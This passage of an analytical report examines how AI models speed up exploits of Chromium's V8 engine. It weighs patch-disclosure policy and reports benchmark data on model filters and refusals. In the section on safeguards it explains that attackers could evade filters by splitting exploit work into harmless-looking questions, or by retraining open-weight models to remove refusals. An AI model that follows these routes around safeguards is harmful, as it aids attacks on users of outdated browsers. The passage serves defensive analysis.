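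Operators also need to choose the browser carefully. Chromium's FAQ warns that Chrome for Testing and the stripped-down chrome-headless-shell, both made for automation, don't update themselves and should be used only with trusted content. A service that takes screenshots of any address a customer enters loads untrusted content. But its operator can update the browser without waiting for users to restart anything, as PostHog did within hours of learning about the attack.

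### Should Chromium's developers publish V8 fixes later?

Pedhapati proposed a more radical change in Hacktron's April post, though he admitted that it "sounds crazy". Chromium's developers could keep a V8 fix private until the stable version of Chrome that contains it is ready, so that attackers could not study the fix before Chrome's users could install it.

Delaying publication of a fix could prevent exposure for Chrome's users but only shorten it for users of apps that update later. As an invented example, suppose developers finish a fix on day 0, Chrome's users have it on day 15, and an exploit takes three days to write once the fix is public. If the developers publish the fix immediately, Chrome's users are exposed for 12 days, and users of an app updated on day 90 are exposed for 87. If the developers wait until day 14, the exploit is ready on day 17, so Chrome's users are not exposed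 and the app's users are exposed for 73 days.

Even that smaller benefit might disappear, because the app's maker and Electron's maintainers would also see the fix 14 days later. If their update was delayed by the same amount, exposure would return to 87 days. Chromium's developers could show Electron's maintainers the fix in advance, but Electron is also open source, so its maintainers would have to keep their own work private too. Giving more embedders early access would also make a leak harder to prevent.

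Google chose to deliver fixes faster instead. It wrote in July 2026 that public disclosure "remains paramount" and that it documents every security bug that reaches Chrome's stable version. It is automating release notes to disclose bugs sooner. This policy doesn't strictly rule out Pedhapati's proposal, which would delay publication only until the stable release. But keeping fixes private would require a second, hidden copy of the code, and fewer people could test each fix before release.

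The Chromium project has also rejected a weaker form of secrecy. In *The Chromium Chronicle #32*, Ressler (2023) told developers not to disguise security fixes or the messages that accompany them, because attackers would work around the disguise. Pedhapati agrees that disguise no longer works, since a model can read every change.

Faster releases have helped before but haven't solved the problem. The Record's *Another Chrome and Edge exploit published online* reports that Google cut the usual patch gap from six weeks to 15 days after researchers drew attention to it in 2019. Even so, both exploits that appeared in the week of the 2021 WeChat attacks targeted V8 flaws with public fixes.

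Calif sees Chromium's quick fixes as evidence that the open-source model works. It adds that bugs found with AI are increasingly likely to be publicly known already. If several people can find the same bug with similar tools, keeping its fix secret for two weeks protects fewer users than it once did.

Chromium's developers already withhold security bug reports, generally until most Chrome users have the fix, and they may wait longer if other products are affected. With a few exceptions, they publish the reports within about 14 weeks of the fix entering the code. Makers of Chromium-based products can apply to see reports earlier, but antivirus companies can't. A product that lags by 90 days would get the fix just before the 14-week limit. Discord's lag in April 2026 was much longer, so many of the reports relevant to its users could already have been public.

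Restricting access to a bug report doesn't stop a skilled reader from working out the bug from the code that fixes it. In January 2026, Google announced a fix for a V8 bug that allowed access to memory outside the intended limits. STAR Labs' *CHECK Removed, Context Confused, Checkmate Achieved* (2026) describes how researchers worked out the cause from the fix and triggered the bug while the report was still restricted and no public demonstration existed.

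Exploit code for an unfixed flaw can also become public by accident. In May 2026, Chromium's bug tracker exposed code for a flaw that Google had known about since 2022 and not fixed, according to ETV Bharat's *Chromium-Based Browsers At Risk As Google Accidentally Publishes Exploit Code* (2026). Google removed the report, but archived copies remained online. The flaw let a website keep a hidden connection to the browser but did not give attackers control of the computer.

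A smaller step would be to publish each fix immediately but withhold the test that triggers the bug. This would probably slow weaker models such as Kimi, which started from such a test in Jaiswal's comparison. It would do less against Claude Mythos Preview, which exploited Firefox flaws without seeing the developers' tests.

Delaying publication would be a poor remedy for products that embed outdated versions of Chromium. It mainly protects people who update Chrome promptly, and faster releases protect the same people without hiding anything from the developers who maintain other products.

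### What safeguards on AI models can stop

AI companies can try to slow down exploit writing by preventing their models from helping. They can add a filter, which is a separate system that checks requests and blocks some of them, and they can train the model itself to refuse.

In the ExploitGym test by Wang and colleagues, OpenAI's default filters stopped GPT-5.5 before it took any action in 88.2 percent of cases. In the rest, the model made an average of 4.4 requests and only explored its environment.

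The 88.2 percent figure is a strong result, but it measures how well the filters recognise an open request for an exploit. Wang and colleagues used their standard instructions and did not disguise the task, whereas an attacker would. Someone could divide the work into harmless-looking questions about a debugger or an object's layout, which is roughly how a person would move a known exploit to another build anyway. A determined attacker would probably get past the filters more often.

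Refusals alone stopped very little in ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. With the filters off, GPT-5.4 refused 36 times and GLM 5.1 refused 23 times.

Filters also hinder people who fix vulnerabilities. OpenAI acknowledges that its safeguards can block legitimate defensive work, and it offers approved users two levels of access. Daybreak Blue removes the filters from general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol for tasks like checking code and testing fixes. Daybreak Red provides models trained specifically for security research. Applicants must prove their identity, accept limits on use and sign legal statements, and OpenAI monitors their activity. Since September 2026, individual users have also needed a hardware security key, which makes their accounts harder to steal.

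OpenAI measured how often its models completed requests for exploit chains, ways around a login and similar work.

| Model | Access | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Ordinary customers | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filters hardly changed Sol's score, so its own refusals must account for nearly all of it on these requests. The ExploitGym result was the reverse, but both the models and the requests were different. ExploitGym presents a contained exercise, whereas one of OpenAI's examples asks for a tool that decrypts a browser's cookies without the owner's permission. If a model decides whether to refuse based on how a request looks, an attacker has an advantage with V8, because testing an exploit on a private copy of an old engine looks just like research.

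Sol can still be used for ordinary security work despite its low score. Techzine's *GPT-5.6 Sol discovered a wp2shell exploit in ten hours* reports that the security company Searchlight Cyber used Sol Ultra to find a serious flaw in WordPress, a program for running websites, and develop a way to use it to run code on the server. This took just over ten hours and cost about $25. Techzine adds that Anthropic's Fable 5 is more restricted for such work, so the protection also depends on which company's model an attacker chooses.

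Vetted access can help embedders indirectly. OpenAI told Google about the V8 flaws it found with GPT-5.6-Cyber before publishing anything, so defenders could start work before attackers had a fix to study. But embedders have to ship a fix for every flaw that defenders find, so a product whose maker updates slowly may end up with more publicly known bugs.

### Why open-weight models limit the effect

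A company can filter requests only if they pass through its own servers. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and train it further to remove its refusals. No one can then monitor its use, close an account or withdraw the model after an attack.

Filters on the leading models therefore delay attackers until open-weight models catch up. Estimates by Jaiswal and AISI suggest that the delay could be months rather than years. Filters might keep many attackers in the 60-day column of the first table while others have already moved to the three-day column. A maker can use the delay to update its engine, turn on the renderer sandbox and move secrets off its rendering servers.

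The delay protects less against recalled exploits, because they are already public and the open models were presumably trained on many of the same pages as the filtered ones. A filter can stop a leading model from repairing an old exploit for an attacker, but it can't remove the original from the web or from a model that someone has already downloaded.
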